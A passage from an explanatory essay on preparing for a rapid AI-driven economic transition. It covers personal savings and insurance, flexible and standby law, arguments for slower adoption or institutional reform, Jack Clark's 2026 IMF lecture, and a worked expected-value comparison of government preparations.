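In an interview with MIT IDE, Hanson advises people to "just prepare and wait" rather than put off preparing until the signs are clear. He expects wages to fall until they barely cover the cost of running an em, so humans would have to live on what they own. He therefore recommends that everyone have assets or insurance before that happens. He also suggests teaching children to be willing to emigrate to the new society.

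The savings a person would need depend on the return. Someone who lives on $40,000 a year of investment income needs $800,000 if their investments return 5% after inflation, but only $80,000 if they return 50%. Modest savings could therefore be enough in a fast-growing economy, if the owner has them in time. Someone who saves $5,000 a year at a 5% return takes about 12 years to reach $80,000. If they started at the first clear sign, three years before annual doubling, they would have about $16,000.

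Insurance could help people who can't save, but an insurer covering a collapse in wages would need assets that rise in value when wages collapse, such as shares in AI and robot companies. A government could hold a fund of such shares for all its citizens. Both approaches depend on choosing the right companies and on owners keeping their property through the transition.

Hanson also discusses legal preparation. In *Flexible Law Wins*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he argues that a five-year changeover would quickly run into existing laws, so the new economy will not first grow in places where even small changes need years of discussion among interested groups. But investors also need to trust that the new rules will last, so an announcement is not enough if the next government could easily reverse it. He thinks local control of policy might help because local rules are easier to change, and he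 points out that contract law lets people agree on very new arrangements without new legislation.

His post is about which places would gain most, but a place that removed its rules fastest could also be the first to suffer an accident. Germany's gas terminal is an example of more limited flexibility. A special law shortened the permit process for one type of project that the country urgently needed, and left the general rules in place.

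### Slowing down or reforming institutions

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman give nearly opposite advice. In their model, a new technology raises productivity but may turn out to be harmful, and people learn over time whether it is. Businesses that have adopted it may be unable to switch back. The best path is to adopt slowly at first, then faster as a disaster seems less likely. Companies adopt too fast if some of the harm falls on others.

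An example with invented numbers shows why waiting can be worthwhile. Suppose that adopting AI throughout an industry brings $10 billion in the first year but has a 20% chance of causing irreversible harm worth $100 billion. Waiting a year would reveal whether the harm would occur. It would cost $10 billion in lost gains and avoid an expected loss of $20 billion, so it would be worth $10 billion. If more powerful AI tripled both the gain and the possible harm, waiting would be worth $30 billion. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model too, faster growth is a reason to adopt AI more slowly if the harm rises in proportion to the gains.

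The argument is weaker if a year is too short to learn anything, or if other countries go ahead. But learning doesn't require a whole economy to wait. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. A trial in a few hospitals could have revealed this within months. Flexible law can also be combined with slow adoption, since an agency that can change rules quickly can tighten them as well as relax them.

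Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that slowing down can provide more time, but don't think it should become a goal in itself. They expect the pace of human and organizational change to limit AI's effects, and want to reform the institutions that cause the delay. For example, if AI finds promising drugs quickly, clinical trials that take years become the obstacle. They would ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing, and how regulators would have to change to accept them.

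They also call resilience, society's ability to absorb harm from AI that no one managed to prevent, the most neglected defense. For pandemics, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest disinfecting indoor air with ultraviolet light, stockpiling protective equipment and building systems to detect new pathogens. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research, since AI agents wrote papers for them that expert reviewers clearly rejected. But their program doesn't depend on this doubt, because reforms that take ten years would have to start even sooner if AI advanced faster than they expect.

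### What Clark asked of policymakers

On October 17, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a lecture to economists and officials at the IMF and World Bank annual meetings in Bangkok. In the text published in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he says the singularity has begun, by which he means that AI is starting to speed up science as a whole. He asked his audience to prepare for more change than they expected.

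His specific requests mostly concerned safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Warns AI Could Transform US Economy by 2030* (2026) reports that he called for international cooperation, and for strict human supervision and transparency when researchers use AI in biology. *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026), from the Chinese news service 财联社, reports that he wanted countries to agree on exceptionally strict rules, and to decide soon how to regulate AI. He also suggested that more countries could take part in the boom by building data centers.

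Clark said governments have only a few years to put safeguards in place. A law proposed on the day of his lecture would come into force in January 2030 if it took as long as the EU AI Act. His forecast of $44 trillion in US output in 2030 implies a much slower change than his language suggests. It requires growth of about 10% a year, and at that rate output takes more than seven years to double.

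Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it stood to gain if investors believed that AI would transform the economy. Its request for strict rules on its own product is harder to explain as salesmanship, although rules can also burden smaller competitors. At a panel the day before, Clark said that companies could not be the only ones making these decisions (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*).

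IMF head Kristalina Georgieva also called for urgent guardrails on that panel, though she expects much slower growth. *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (Georgieva, 2026) suggests that AI could add about half a percentage point a year to growth over the next decade. That would make output about 5% larger after ten years than it would be without AI.

### Choosing between two preparations

Suppose a government has $10 billion to spend and is considering two projects (all figures are invented). One is a standby agency to license and inspect robot factories, which is worth $200 billion if a short transition happens and nothing otherwise. The other is a system that can pay every resident within a week, which is worth $60 billion if a short transition happens and $15 billion otherwise, because it also helps in recessions and pandemics.

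Let p be the chance of a short transition during the projects' lifetime. In billions of dollars, the expected gains after costs are

agency: 200p − 10

payment system: 60p + 15(1 − p) − 10 = 45p + 5.

The agency is worth building only if p is above 5%, and beats the payment system only if p is above about 10%.

This assumes that the government has to pay for everything now. If the agency takes five years to set up and the warning time is three, waiting for a clear sign means opening it too late. But suppose that the government can spend $2 billion now on a draft law, a small staff and a list of inspectors, and that this cuts the remaining work to one year. It would spend the other $8 billion only after a warning. With a 15% chance of a false alarm, the expected gain is

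200p − 2 − 8(p + 0.15) = 192p − 3.2.

| Expected gain, $ billion | p = 2% | p = 5% | p = 10% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full agency now | −6 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Payment system now | 5.9 | 7.3 | 9.5 | 14 |
| Groundwork for the agency now, the rest after a warning | 0.6 | 6.4 | 16 | 35.2 |

Groundwork is better than building the full agency at every probability in the table, and it is better than the payment system once p is above about 6%. But its advantage depends on getting at least a year of warning. At p = 20%, building the full agency now is better if the chance of that much warning is below 87%. If the agency could be built in less than a year even without groundwork, the government could wait and save the $2 billion.

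The research organization RAND recommends a similar approach for US strategy on superintelligence. According to Clark's summary in *Import AI 473* (2026), the government should spend money now to keep its options open, because nobody knows which path AI will take. It would develop technology to verify possible international agreements, train regulators and write "break-glass" plans for crises. Each of these measures is cheap compared with the program it would make possible.

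### Could preparing for a rare case do harm?

Critics can object that most of this effort would be wasted, since a short transition will probably not happen. The money may matter less than the attention of legislators and senior officials, who could spend the same months on problems that certainly exist. A government can't write a detailed plan for every unlikely emergency.

The more serious objection is that fear of a fast transition leads to bad policy. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that rapid progress could push governments into hasty measures, such as overly broad or unenforceable restrictions on AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* describes the downsides of exceptional powers over new technology and argues for resilience measures that don't need them. A government that believed it had only two years might also give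 itself emergency powers and keep them even if the danger passed or never existed.

The usual reply is that many preparations are useful at any speed. Fast payment systems help in ordinary recessions, and pandemic defenses work against diseases that have nothing to do with AI. Better statistics on AI are useful even to people who expect slow change. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026) reports that an April 2026 IMF staff note stresses how much AI's benefits depend on adoption and recommends better tracking of adoption and its effects on workers.

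This reply is convincing for the first few billion dollars, but it doesn't cover everything. In the example, at p = 20%, a government that bought only the payment system would give up more than half of the possible gain. A payment system also does nothing to stop a small group from seizing power with AI. Preparations against that need a separate justification, though limits on who can command automated weapons would also be useful in a slow transition.

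Advance planning can also make rash policy less likely, because legislators can debate a standby law for months before anyone needs it. But they have to write it before they know what the technology will look like. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls that this uncertainty made good AI policy hard to design even where politicians were willing to act. Standby laws should therefore specify as little as possible about the technology, and their powers should expire after a fixed period unless legislators renew them. In an economy that doubles every year, that period should probably be months, since a rule written for the start of the transition could be badly out of date by the end.
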